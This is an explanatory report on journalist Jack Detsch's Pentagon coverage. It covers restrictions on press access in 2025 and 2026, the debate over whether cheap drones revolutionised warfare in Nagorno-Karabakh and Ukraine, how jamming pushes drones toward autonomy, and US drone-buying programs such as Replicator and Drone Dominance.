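# Jack Detsch's reporting on drones, military technology and the Pentagon's AI

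## Who Jack Detsch is and what he covers

Jack Detsch is an American journalist who covers the Pentagon for Politico, a news organization in the Washington area. "The Pentagon" is the common name for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and for its headquarters in Arlington, Virginia. Detsch follows the military services, the commands that run US operations abroad, and the officials who compete for influence over both. Before Politico, he reported on defense and cybersecurity for Foreign Policy, Al-Monitor and The Christian Science Monitor.

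Reporters on this beat matter to the public argument over military AI because few of the facts are public. Much of the work is classified, and companies guard their test results. Most of what an outsider knows about a given program comes from officials who want it funded, contractors who want to sell it, and the reporters who question them. Members of Congress use the reporting too. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, published a biography titled *Jack Detsch* when it gave him a fellowship. The biography credits him with stories that lawmakers used to press the Trump and Biden administrations on arms control and Chinese investment. The foundation doesn't name the lawmakers or the stories, so the claim is hard to check from the biography alone.

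### Career

Early in his career, Detsch worked for KQED and KALW, two public radio stations in the San Francisco Bay Area, and as an editorial assistant at The Diplomat, a magazine about Asia and the Pacific. At the magazine, he covered subjects from military problems in South Asia to robotics, according to *Jack Detsch*, his staff biography at The Christian Science Monitor. He joined the Monitor next and wrote for Passcode, its project on digital security and privacy. From the paper's Boston headquarters, he broke stories about a news app that the Islamic State had built and the group's lists of Americans to kill. He also started a podcast on security. He then moved to Washington to cover intelligence, defense and cybersecurity for the paper.

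He then became Pentagon correspondent for Al-Monitor, a news organization that covers the Middle East, and wrote about the Defense Department's role in US relations with the region. In 2019 the Forum on the Arms Trade, a network of experts on weapons transfers, gave him its exemplary media award for covering the first Trump administration's Yemen policy. The United States was then selling weapons to Saudi Arabia, which led a coalition fighting in Yemen's civil war.

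Detsch was a staff writer at the international affairs magazine Foreign Policy from 2020 to 2024, according to his author page, *Jack Detsch*. He and his colleague Robbie Gramer wrote Situation Report, which Foreign Policy's *Newsletters* describes as a weekly digest of national security, defense and cybersecurity news. In March 2021 he wrote about the role of drones in the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. The Böll fellowship also dates from his time at the magazine. He planned to use it to report on Europe's efforts to revive its defense industry, the buildup of NATO battle groups facing Russia, and the Ukrainian civilians who were supplying the front.

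Detsch moved from Foreign Policy to Politico sometime between around the end of September 2024, when his last Foreign Policy articles appeared, and April 15, 2025, by which time he had a Politico byline. In November 2025, Military Reporters & Editors (2025), an association of journalists who cover the armed forces, listed him as a Politico defense reporter and gave him and his colleague Daniel Lippman its prize for the year's best breaking news by a large news organization.

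### How he reports

The prize was for four stories about a hunt for leakers inside the Pentagon. On April 15, 2025, Lippman and Detsch reported that the department had put two top officials on leave in the investigation. They reported a third suspension the next day, and on April 18 they reported the departure of a top aide to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The last article, written with Rachael Bade and Paul McLeary and published on April 22, described the rivalries within Hegseth's staff. The judges credited Lippman and Detsch with revealing that the officials lost their jobs because of the leak investigation, and with being first to report the feud between Hegseth's chief of staff and other appointees.

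A suspension is easier to confirm than a feud. Somebody signed an order, and the department, the official or a competing newspaper can refute a false report within hours. A feud leaves less evidence. The people who know most about it are taking part in it, and each gains something from a particular version. They rarely talk unless the reporter agrees to leave out their names. A reporter can look for people on opposite sides who give the same account, but readers cannot repeat that check and have to trust the reporter and the editors.

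Anonymous sources raise the same difficulty when the subject is a weapon. An unnamed official may be the only person willing to disclose that a drone program is late or that its software fails when the enemy jams the radio. That official may also work for a competing program that wants its funding. The disclosure can still be accurate, but readers who don't know who the official is can't judge what he or she left out.

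A named officer takes responsibility for a statement, which is valuable, but readers still need evidence that it is true. In March 2026, for example, another reporter spent two days at Fort Polk, Louisiana, with Gen. Randy George, then the Army's top officer, watching paratroopers train with drones and driverless vehicles. According to the reporter's newsletter, Axios' *Future of Defense* (2026), George said that one unit on a training rotation had been "300% more lethal using the machines" and that the Army had the data. The quotation shows what George was telling the public, but it does not establish the figure, because he did not explain what the Army had counted as lethality, what it had compared the unit with, or how hard the opposing side had tried to jam the drones.

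A reporter who has the text of a contract or a directive can confirm its wording and dates without depending on anyone's memory. But the drones the Pentagon agreed to buy may arrive late or not work, and a directive on AI records only what commanders are supposed to do. A reporter has to go back to people to learn what commanders actually do.

Detsch has reported from 17 countries, according to Military Reporters & Editors, including from a US-run air base in the Somali desert and from the cockpit of a Swedish assault boat in the Stockholm archipelago. He was among the first reporters to get into the International Donor Coordination Center, which Western countries set up after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 to organize military aid. On a visit, a reporter can watch equipment in use and talk with people too junior to appear at a briefing. At Fort Polk, an officer told the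 Axios writer that robotic vehicles had cut resupply work on the drop zone by half, and several soldiers said they had yet to see one tip over. These useful details came from people who had used the machines that week. But the military decides which base a reporter sees and when, and an exercise may not show how equipment would perform in war.

### Access to the Pentagon in 2025 and 2026

For decades, reporters with a Pentagon badge had desks in the building and could walk its unclassified corridors without an escort. They could stop at a service's press office with a question, or run into an officer who knew that the official account was wrong. Hegseth's department took most of this access away in stages, and Politico was among the first outlets affected. On January 31, 2025, the Pentagon announced a "rotation" of office space. Politico, The New York Times, NBC and NPR lost their places,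 according to Columbia Journalism Review. Most of the replacements were sympathetic to the administration, such as Breitbart News and One America News Network, though the liberal HuffPost also got a desk.

In May 2025 Hegseth barred reporters from several areas, including the corridors around his own office, unless they had approval and an escort. The Pentagon Press Association, which represents reporters on the beat, objected that the rule also cut them off from the military services' press officers. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Pete Hegseth restricts journalists’ access inside Pentagon* (2025) reports that on September 19 the department issued a 17-page memo requiring officials to approve information before its release, even if it was unclassified. Reporters had to sign the rules or risk losing their badges.

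After protests, the department revised the text. The Pentagon Press Association (2025) acknowledged on October 8 that reporters no longer had to express agreement with the policy, but said the negotiations had gone less well than it had hoped. The revised rules still let the Pentagon treat a reporter as a security risk for "soliciting" information from personnel not authorized to release it. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, argued that a signature meant only that a reporter understood the policy. Reporters answered that their job is to ask officials for information, so acknowledging in writing that they could lose their badges for asking was much the same as consenting. Politico announced that it would not sign, as did Reuters, Fox News, Newsmax and many others that TribLive listed. Politico's position does not show what Detsch himself thinks of the rules.

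On October 15 dozens of reporters handed in their badges. Bauder (2025), in *Journalists turn in access badges, exit Pentagon*, put the association's membership at 101 people from 56 outlets and found that only One America News Network had signed. A week later, however, Parnell said that more than 60 journalists had accepted the policy, including 26 from 18 outlets in the old press corps. He did not identify them (The Washington Times, 2025), so nobody outside the department could compare his list with the association's.

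The New York Times sued in December 2025. On March 20, 2026, Judge Paul Friedman of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon's policy for revoking badges violated the First and Fifth Amendments, and he ordered the Pentagon to return seven Times journalists' credentials. He found that the policy's real purpose was "to weed out disfavored journalists." Three days later the Pentagon announced that it would close the reporters' offices, move them to an annex and require escorts throughout the building. Friedman held in April that these changes defied his order. On April 27 a divided appeals panel let the escorts continue while the government appealed (AP, 2026). The Times filed a second suit in May over the revised rules (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2026). Friedman blocked the escort requirement again in June, and the appeals court reinstated it on July 16. Singh (2026),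 in *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists*, quotes the panel as reasoning that an escort rule that applies to everyone is probably not serious enough to count as retaliation against one newspaper. The ruling was interim, with the full appeal still to be heard.

The lawsuits reflect a disagreement about where leaks come from. According to ABC30's *Pentagon can restrict journalists' access, make them be escorted for now* (2026), the Pentagon told the appeals court that it had found a correlation between reporters' unescorted access and leaks of sensitive information. That correlation is weak evidence, because reporters are probably in the building most often when there is most to report, and a source can leak by phone. The best-known disclosure of Hegseth's tenure came through a group chat on the messaging app Signal, not through access to the building. In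 March 2025 someone added the editor of The Atlantic to the chat by mistake, and he saw Hegseth post details of an attack in Yemen while it was going on.

The effect on coverage is harder to measure. Several reporters told Bauder that they would carry on from outside and that some sources would keep talking, though threats from the Pentagon's leaders had frightened others. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Pentagon Press Corps Is Gone* (2025) reported that some people expected military journalism to improve once reporters left the building. They have a point about the biggest stories, which seldom begin at a briefing. But a press officer used to be able to clear up routine technical questions in a few minutes, such as whether a drone order had arrived or which office now ran an AI project. Without that help, a reporter relies more on companies, congressional staff, former officials and foreign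 diplomats, all of whom have their own interests. One wire-service reporter told Columbia Journalism Review that the embassies of close allies had become far more willing to talk than the Pentagon.

Sources inside the Pentagon now run a higher risk as well. In October 2026, Lt. Gen. Brett Sylvia, a senior planner on the Joint Staff, which serves the country's top military officers, was fired over accusations that he had leaked classified information (Stewart, 2026, *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information*). Whether or not the accusations are true, other officers will have noticed that his three-star rank did not protect him.

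### Terms

A few terms recur on this beat, and officials and companies do not always use them carefully. An FPV (first-person-view) drone is small and cheap, and its pilot steers it through a live video feed, often straight into the target. A loitering munition circles until it or its operator finds a target and then dives on it, which is why newspapers also call it a kamikaze drone. One example is the Switchblade, which a soldier at Fort Polk described to Axios as "artillery on easy mode."

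"Attritable" equipment is cheap enough that commanders can afford to lose it. Whether a drone qualifies depends more on the force's budget than on the drone itself, since one that the US Army can afford to lose by the hundred may be too valuable for a poorer force to risk. Soldiers and suppliers argue about where to draw the line between attritable equipment and "exquisite" equipment, which is costly and scarce. One person at Fort Polk wanted "the Honda Civic" of drones.

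An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once it is activated. A driverless ammunition truck is autonomous but isn't a weapon, and a drone that holds its own course isn't an autonomous weapon if a soldier picks the target. A human "in the loop" approves each attack, while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it. If that person does nothing, because he is busy or the radio has failed, a weapon with a human in the loop holds its fire, but one with a human on the loop attacks.

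## Whether cheap drones have changed war

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous enclave in the South Caucasus that Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought over since the last years of the Soviet Union. In the fall of 2020, Azerbaijan won a war there in about six weeks. Armenia lost part of the enclave in the fighting and gave up seven regions around it under the agreement of November 9, according to an Armenian news report, *U.S. Army using Karabakh conflict to study drone warfare* (2021). Azerbaijan had released many videos of its drones destroying Armenian convoys and ammunition depots, and armies elsewhere studied the footage.

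In *The U.S. Army goes to school on Nagorno-Karabakh conflict*, published in Foreign Policy on March 30, 2021, Detsch (2021) described what the Army was learning from the war. He relied mainly on Col. Scott Shaw, the outgoing head of the Asymmetric Warfare Group, an Army unit that sent advisers abroad to help troops deal with threats such as roadside bombs. Shaw's main point was that "a less funded nation can do combined arms warfare," in which aircraft, armor, artillery and infantry support one another. Most countries could never afford enough aircraft for this. Azerbaijan instead used Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, which are reusable armed drones, and loitering munitions, many of them Israeli. These hit Armenian armor and also supply columns that had not yet reached the front.

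Pentagon officials had long accepted that they could not count on controlling the air in a war with China. Now, Detsch reported, much poorer countries could buy a respectable air force mostly off the shelf. Shaw wanted American troops to hide better and move more often. He pointed out that a crew can hide a vehicle but not the tracks that lead to it. Constant movement is also hard to sustain, because it uses up food, water and fuel, and soldiers still have to sleep.

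The evidence for all this was weaker than the videos suggested. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, claimed that his forces had destroyed or captured nearly 250 tanks and credited Turkish drones with helping to destroy more than $1 billion worth of equipment. Detsch wrote that it was unclear how accurate such figures were, and Shaw said disinformation had made the fighting hard to follow. Experts also could not tell Detsch whether drones favored the attacker or the defender. A few days earlier, Jack Watling, a British land warfare analyst, had warned against extrapolating too far, in a passage that appears in the American Foreign Policy Council's *Jack Watling discusses the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict* (2021). He still thought the spread of precision strike raised serious questions for Europe's medium-sized powers.

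Ukraine also had TB2s, but it lost nearly all of them within months of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, according to *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026), an explainer by the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza. Conventional air defenses could shoot them down, and smaller, cheaper drones took over. Shaw's warning to American soldiers has held up better than the TB2, the aircraft that prompted it. Iran has since used drones to kill and wound US troops, according to a Fortune (2026) story about senators who wanted the Army to explain why it was eliminating a specialized drone unit in the 173rd Airborne Brigade. In 2021 the Army had been about to close Shaw's unit as well, so that its people could prepare for a major-power war.

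### Detsch on Ukraine's drones

Detsch's *Ukraine's Cheap Drones Are Decimating Russia's Tanks* (Foreign Policy, April 9, 2024) cites a NATO official who said that FPV drones accounted for more than two-thirds of the Russian tanks Ukraine had destroyed in the preceding months. The share was high partly because Washington was holding up money and artillery shells at the time, so Ukrainian units were using drones where they would otherwise have used artillery.

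The drones cost about $400 each, and many could carry 10 pounds of explosives or more. They normally flew no farther than about 10 kilometers, were hard to aim at night and in cloud, and sometimes blew up in midair or failed to explode. Rob Lee, of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told Detsch that fewer than half hit their targets and that destroying one tank could take 10 or more. Ten drones cost $4,000, or $8,000 if Lee meant 10 hits and half the drones miss, and either sum is a small fraction of the price of a tank. Experienced pilots were scarcer than drones, since Lee said that they scored the kills.

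A Ukrainian official told Detsch that drones could not replace the 155-millimeter artillery shell. Artillery can sustain a higher rate of fire, its shells make a bigger explosion, and jammers cannot divert them. The NATO official also said that Ukraine was hitting about 80 percent of Shaheds, the long-range, Iranian-designed drones that Russia uses to attack Ukrainian cities, with machine guns and other small-caliber weapons. He spoke anonymously under the alliance's rules, and the article gives no independent count. Detsch compared cheap drones to the improvised bombs of the Iraq War and wrote that the drones had revolutionized the battlefield "for now."

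### The case for a revolution

Strategists use the term "revolution in military affairs" for a change in technology that makes established ways of fighting unreliable and forces armies to reorganize. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, former Ukrainian defense minister Andriy Zagorodnyuk (2026) argues that drones meet this definition. He writes that precision weapons were expensive in the 1990s, so Western armies bought few and relied on accuracy instead of numbers. Ukraine reportedly made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025, most of them small FPVs, so it can have both accuracy and numbers.

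Detsch reports that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's force and inflict over 80 percent of enemy casualties. The Kyiv Independent attributes about 80 percent of all battlefield casualties to small explosive drones, while a Carnegie Endowment (2026) podcast summary links an estimated 70 percent to drones. These figures measure slightly different things, and they may overstate drones' share because drones film their own hits. Even at 70 percent, drones would be the main cause of death and injury in Europe's largest war since 1945.

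Zagorodnyuk also thinks that control of the air has split into layers, so an army can keep enemy jets away and still have hundreds of small drones flying over its trenches. The United States faced a version of this problem in 2026. ABC News' *In Iran fight, US scrambles to adapt* (2026) reported in March that Iranian drones at times got through American air defenses. Semafor's *US develops cheaper drones in arms shift* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that by August the United States had lost more than a quarter of its Reapers in the war. Reapers are large drones priced at up to $50 million each. Ukrainian operators had also "easily" beaten US forces in exercises that year.

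Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary in 2025, called drones "the threat of humanity's lifetime" on CBS, according to Daily Wire's *‘Flying IEDs’*. He wanted every infantryman to have a drone, and he often cited the price of a single Ukrainian operation.

### What the bomber strike cost

On June 1, 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched 117 FPV drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and attacked the bombers that fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. Schere (2025), in *Driscoll says Army must talk with manufacturers of drones*, put the price at roughly $800 a drone and the damage at $7 billion, which was the SBU's own estimate. The sum is short:

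117 × $800 = $93,600

$7 billion ÷ $93,600 ≈ 75,000

On those numbers, each dollar's worth of drones destroyed about $75,000 worth of aircraft. Driscoll gives a higher ratio in The Droning Company's *Army Secretary says U.S. Army is Learning from Ukraine Conflict* (2025), saying that Ukraine took out almost $10 billion worth of equipment with $100,000 worth of drones, or almost $100,000 for every dollar.

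Reported prices for one drone range from about $400, in Shuster, Lee and Waxman's *Sneak Attack* (2025), to $2,000, in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wrecked Russian bombers with $2,000 drones* (2026). The total therefore runs from $46,800 to $234,000, a difference that hardly matters beside billions. More importantly, the total leaves out everything else the operation needed, and nobody has published what that cost. Preparation took 18 months, according to *‘Spider’s Web’ Warning* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The SBU had to smuggle the drones into Russia in crates, find trucks and drivers, and keep the operation secret.

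The damage figure is just as uncertain. The SBU said it had hit 41 aircraft, but DroneXL (2026) reported that a senior NATO official later put the number destroyed at 10 to 13. President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed that the attack had damaged or destroyed 34 percent of Russia's cruise missile bombers, a figure that appears in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*. CNAS counted around 10 percent of the bomber fleet as crippled. If the $7 billion covers all 41 aircraft equally and only the 10 total losses are counted, the damage falls to about $1.7 billion. Even if the whole operation cost a hundred times as much as the drones, Ukraine would still have destroyed roughly $180 worth of aircraft for each dollar it spent.

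The monetary value may even understate the loss, because Russia no longer makes these bombers and cannot replace them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Experts Weigh in on Lessons Learned From Ukraine’s Drone Attack*. But the cost ratio came from a surprise attack on expensive aircraft parked in the open, so it is a poor guide to what a drone usually achieves against a soldier in a cellar.

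### The case for gradual change

*Evolution Not Revolution*, a 2024 study of the war by CNAS defense analyst Stacie Pettyjohn, argued that drones had changed the battlefield in stages and had not made older weapons obsolete. Pettyjohn still took drones seriously, and she coauthored the CNAS warning that the United States was unprepared for an attack like the one on Russia's bombers. Since her study, the war has come to involve far more drones, with much longer ranges.

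Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, argues in *America's Drone Delusion* (2025) that the lessons Americans have taken from Ukraine don't apply to a conflict with China. Geography supports much of his argument. The FPV drones in Detsch's 2024 article flew about 10 kilometers, and the Taiwan Strait is roughly 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. Zagorodnyuk would reply that small FPVs are only the beginning. He describes Ukrainian drones that strike 30 to 300 kilometers behind the front, and he compares today's models to early muskets. He concedes that armies still need armor and artillery, but he doesn't think this rules out a revolution, because earlier revolutions also left most old weapons in use.

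The two camps disagree more about how much war must change to count as a "revolution" than about what drones do. A more useful question, which Detsch's experts left open in 2021, is whether drones help an army take ground or only stop the other side from taking it.

In Ukraine, the evidence that drones can stop an advance is strong. By July 2025 drones had created a "gray zone" six to 12 miles wide between the armies, according to the Progressive Policy Institute, and small groups of Russians were trying to cross it on motorbikes because even tank crews hesitated. Drones spot any large force as it gathers and attack it before it can move. Meduza reports that advancing a hundred meters can take days or weeks of preparation, and that artillery and aircraft dropping glide bombs still do much of that work. Drones carry too little explosive to clear fortifications or even solid basements, so the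 defenders, including the drone pilots, survive. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia had "achieved literally nothing" in its spring offensive.

Azerbaijan did take ground in 2020, but it had many more capable drones than Armenia and faced defenses that could not cope with them. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has had that advantage for long. The best evidence that drones can help an army advance comes from longer-range strikes. The Institute for the Study of War found that Russian FPVs have made important Ukrainian supply roads too dangerous for normal use. Cutting off supplies can prepare an advance. Forbes' *Ukrainian AI Drones Are Tearing Into Russian Logistics* reports that the institute also saw Ukrainian commanders combining such strikes with ground maneuvers. But the institute's analyst George Barros credited Ukraine with only a "marginal upper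 hand" in drone technology, which is little reason to expect a breakthrough.

### Why jamming pushes both armies toward autonomy

Countermeasures could still reverse the drones' advantage. Defenses are developing so quickly that Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, doubts aerial drones will remain decisive for long. The oldest defense is jamming, and both sides' responses to it explain much of the interest in AI at the front.

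An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio signals. One carries video to the pilot, and the other carries the pilot's commands to the drone. A jammer drowns out the commands by broadcasting noise on the same frequency. A jammer near the drone has an advantage because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the pilot is 10 kilometers from the drone and the jammer is on a tank 100 meters ahead of it, the pilot's signal has to travel 100 times as far, so from an equally powerful transmitter it arrives 10,000 times weaker. The link therefore tends to fail just before impact, when the pilot most needs it. Hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

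Drone pilots responded to early jamming by changing frequency. According to Meduza, pilots of commercial Mavic quadcopters had new software for this within months of the first jamming. But jammers can cover more frequencies too, so drone makers looked for ways to do without the radio.

One way around jamming is a fiber-optic cable, which the drone unspools behind it as it flies. The cable carries video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. The Dispatch describes cables up to 20 kilometers long. The weight of the spool reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry, and the cable can snag or break.

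The alternative is terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over the last stretch. The pilot flies until the target appears on the screen, then locks on to it. The software follows the target from one video frame to the next and corrects the drone's course, so the drone can keep going if the link breaks. *Ukranian Drones*, an account of Ukrainian pilots using this equipment, describes new drones that can chase and strike a target after the lock with no further human involvement. A person still chooses the target, but when the link is dead, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks into view.

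Terminal guidance doesn't help if jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target to lock on to. The obvious next step is to let the software search for targets too, which would make the drone an autonomous weapon. A shortage of people adds to the pressure to automate, since each drone now needs at least one trained operator. In July 2026 Meduza judged that drones in wide use were not yet autonomous weapons, because they had only elements of machine vision and could not find targets and decide to kill on their own.

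Jamming makes autonomy more attractive, but armies can also try to keep operators connected to their drones, and a good enough signal relay can make autonomy less urgent. Russia has put cameras on long-range attack drones and linked them in mesh networks, in which each drone relays signals for the others, so that operators can steer them onto targets in Kyiv. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) described the method in October.

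### What works in 2026

Jamming alone no longer stops the better drones, but it still makes the enemy pay for cable, software or better radios, which matters for a weapon valued for its low price. Watling and his colleagues anticipated this in research that The Economist previewed in *How cheap drones are transforming warfare in Ukraine* (2024). They found that an FPV drone with a good chance of destroying an armored vehicle needed an infrared sensor for night missions, a radio that resists interference, a large antenna and enough thrust to lift five kilograms of explosive.

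Armor has a mixed record against drones. It took more than 70 drone strikes to knock out one Russian tank covered in improvised metal, according to Trench Art's *70 Drone Strikes to Kill 1 'Difficult' Porcupine Tank*. But the metal can also block the driver's view and slow the tank. In another assault, Russian crews relied on a new anti-drone shield instead of scrap metal, and dozens of their tanks burned, according to Trench Art's *Russia's New Tank Protections Couldn't Stop The Deluge Of Tiny Drones*.

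Interceptor drones are the most promising defense. Meduza found that they work well when radar, cameras or microphones are used to direct them. They probably miss more often than anti-aircraft missiles, but they are cheap enough for a crew to send another. Their range is short, and covering a whole country takes huge numbers of trained people. Radar is almost useless against small FPVs at the front, and soldiers still rely largely on cameras and their own eyes. Machine guns have trouble hitting a target that may be in view for less than a second. Lasers need a large power source and suffer in bad weather. A microwave weapon called Leonidas disabled 49 drones at once in a test, but as of July no army had used such a weapon in combat.

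Russia now sends faster, jet-powered versions of the Shahed, and in August Ukraine was looking for new interceptors to stop them. *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (Rushton, 2026) described a night attack on Kyiv that killed 15 people and daytime drone strikes that killed two more. The 80 percent success rate that the NATO official gave Detsch in 2024 applied to slower, propeller-driven Shaheds. *Ukraine rushes to develop defenses against Russian jet-powered drones* (Chkhikvadze, 2026) reported that in November Ukraine was still rushing to develop a defense and Russia was still not advancing on the ground.

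## Whether the Pentagon can buy drones fast enough to match China

The US military acquires around 50,000 drones a year, while Russia makes 4 million and China 8 million, according to *What Ukraine's 'Amazon-for-war' website can teach the US* (Clerkin, 2026). China's total probably includes many civilian drones, but factories that make those can often switch to military ones. In *China's Burgeoning Drone Arsenal Shows Power of Civil-Military Fusion*, Singer and Van Oudenaren (2025) expect China to use drones on an unprecedented scale if it attacks Taiwan, and think its manufacturing capacity would be a huge advantage in a long war. Since 2023, two US administrations have tried to narrow the gap.

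### Detsch on a wind farm and a missile shortage

In *Deep in the Heart of Texas, a Chinese Wind Farm Raises Eyebrows*, published in Foreign Policy on June 25, Detsch and Gramer (2020) reported that the Trump administration would let a Chinese-owned company build a wind farm near Laughlin Air Force Base, the Air Force's largest pilot training base. Their source was an unnamed person familiar with the decision. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a panel of federal agencies, had found no current threat to national security. The company still had to keep its turbines from interfering with low-level training flights, and the Air Force and a Pentagon office were reviewing its plans. Some lawmakers feared that China could use the site to spy on troops or gain a foothold in the power grid.

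This may be one of the stories on Chinese investment that, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, lawmakers used. Senators Ted Cruz and John Cornyn and Representative Will Hurd, all Texas Republicans, asked the Treasury secretary for a classified briefing on the wind farm. In their letter, which Cruz's office included in *Sens. Cruz, Cornyn, Rep. Hurd Highlight National Security Concerns with Chinese Investment*, they cited "reports" of the main investor's ties to the Chinese Communist Party but did not name them, so the link to Detsch is unconfirmed. State lawmakers later forced out the company but not the wind farm, according to AP's *Texas drove out Chinese firm, not the wind farm it planned* (2023). A nearby ranch owner who fought the project told the AP that national security had stirred up more anger than the environment. Some opponents therefore had reasons for raising the alarm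 about China that had little to do with the air base.

Detsch has also covered the shortage of air defense missiles, which is one reason the Pentagon wants cheaper weapons. Small Wars Journal (2026) credits him, Paul McLeary and Chris Lunday with a Politico story, published by mid-March 2026, on how the Iran war threatened Ukraine's supply of Patriot interceptors. The United States and its partners had fired hundreds of Patriots, possibly as many as 1,000, in the opening weeks of the war, and European officials warned that deliveries to Ukraine could slow. A search found no article by Detsch on Replicator or US drone purchases.

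### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator in late August 2023. She wanted to overcome what she called China's biggest advantage, "which is mass: more ships, more missiles, more people," according to The Japan Times (2023). The United States could not quickly build enough ships and missiles to cancel that advantage. Hicks proposed fielding thousands of attritable autonomous systems, in the air and elsewhere, within 18 to 24 months. They would cost less, put fewer people in danger and be easier to update.

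The Pentagon's focus on China predates its Replicator initiative. At a panel on Replicator, the moderator traced that focus to the defense strategy of Jim Mattis, President Trump's first defense secretary, who had told the services to pay more attention to China (transcript in Brookings (2025)). Jamming was part of the case for autonomy. Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the US military needs weapons that can finish a mission without human control, because communications around Taiwan may be impossible.

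The Diplomat's *Is the US Military Learning the Wrong Lessons About Drones?* (2023) questioned whether an organization as byzantine as the Pentagon could meet the deadline, and argued that the war in Ukraine was showing the limits of unmanned systems.

The 24 months ran out in August 2025. TribLive noted in a story about the Army's later drone plans that the Pentagon had given no update on Replicator's status. Without a count, outsiders can't tell whether the program delivered thousands of systems or far fewer. Hicks and her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, have since published a history of the program, *Move Fast and Scale*, which discusses its early results and draws lessons about setting goals and aligning incentives. They know better than most why the department made its choices, but they are judging their own work. Under Trump, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) absorbed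 Replicator.

### Drone Dominance

Hegseth began his own push on July 10, 2025, with a memo, "Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance." He told the Pentagon to treat small drones like ammunition instead of airplanes and let more units buy them, according to Defense One's *Drones are now bullets* (2025). A military tracks each aircraft, certifies it to fly and investigates if it crashes, whereas it expects soldiers to use up ammunition.

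Most of the memo's deadlines were for paperwork and training. Review boards had 30 days to answer a request to arm a drone, and officials had a week to certify a battery. Hegseth also wanted three new test sites within 90 days, mock drone battles in training the next year, and dominance in small drones by the end of 2027 (deadlines from Fox News, *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge*). These changes could remove delays, but they did not themselves pay for any drones.

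The money came from Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, which provided about $1 billion for a program called Drone Dominance. In early December 2025 the Pentagon asked companies whether they could make some 300,000 drones quickly and cheaply, as Lopez (2025), in *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, reported for the department's own news service. The program's website, which UNITED24 Media quotes, set a target of 30,000 deliveries by July 2026. The Pentagon planned to buy more than 200,000 drones by 2027 and more than 300,000 by early 2028. Straight Arrow News' *US and Ukraine draft first step toward drone defense deal* puts the budget at $1.1 billion, which gives an average price:

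$1.1 billion ÷ 300,000 ≈ $3,700 per drone

That is about nine times the $400 Detsch reported for a Ukrainian FPV drone in 2024, although some of the money may pay for other things.

The Army has a larger goal. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said in November 2025 that it would buy a million drones over the next two to three years, according to Schere (2025), in *Flexible procurement models eyed for Army's push to buy 1 million drones*. Compared with purchases of 50,000 a year, that means:

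1,000,000 ÷ 3 years ≈ 333,000 a year, almost 7 times the old rate

1,000,000 ÷ 2 years = 500,000 a year, 10 times the old rate

Even the slower schedule would probably require more drones each year than all American companies now make. razomua.media's *American Testing Ground for Ukrainian Drones* cites industry data that put total American production at about 300,000 drones, while one Ukrainian manufacturer planned to make more than 3 million FPV drones in 2026. Ukraine expected to make 6 to 7 million drones that year, or 16,000 to 19,000 a day. At that pace, its factories would need about three days to match a year of American purchases and about two months to match the Army's million.

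On March 3, 2026, senators questioned the officials in charge of Drone Dominance and the DAWG. An opening statement at the hearing described both the Pentagon and the American commercial drone industry as "years behind the curve" (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

The administration's 2027 budget request then included about $54 billion for the DAWG, nearly 50 times the budget of Drone Dominance. At $3,700 each, that would buy more than 14 million drones, far more than American factories could supply, so much of the money would have to go to larger and costlier systems. That fits the approach described in *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* (Klare, 2025), in which the department buys vast numbers of disposable drones and fewer expensive, highly capable ones.

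In July 2026 Hegseth put a new office in charge of both drones and defenses against them. Its head is called the direct reporting portfolio manager (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The office took authority from the military services (Scanlon, 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). A single buyer can give manufacturers steadier orders, but the services still have to train the people who will use the drones.

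Most of the $54 billion still appeared to depend on Congress that fall. Oliverio (2026) reported on October 14, in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, that Hegseth was seeking $50 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority in the Senate pass a budget bill. Until Congress provides the money, manufacturers have little reason to build factories for the drones it would buy.

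### The argument for buying in bulk now

Hegseth argues for cheap drones partly on defensive grounds. "We cannot afford to shoot down cheap drones with $2 million dollar missiles," he said in a video accompanying Fox News' *War Secretary Pete Hegseth highlights America's 'Drone Dominance' push*. He added that American forces needed large numbers of attack drones of their own.

In *We Can't Buy Our Way Out*, T.X. Hammes argues that factories cannot produce large numbers of current US weapons in the next few years, so more money won't close the gap with China soon enough. He wants the Pentagon to concentrate on air, land, sea and undersea precision weapons that fit in containers and can be mass-produced. He considers this the only way to deter China or to keep fighting in a long war.

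Some supporters think the department still resists the change. Dan Caldwell, a former Hegseth adviser whom the Pentagon fired in April 2025, told Politico that many officers and civilian officials were still planning around Desert Storm, Iraq and Afghanistan. He said most of the attention and money still went to "major prestige acquisition programs" such as the F-35 fighter, the Sentinel nuclear missile and more Navy ships.

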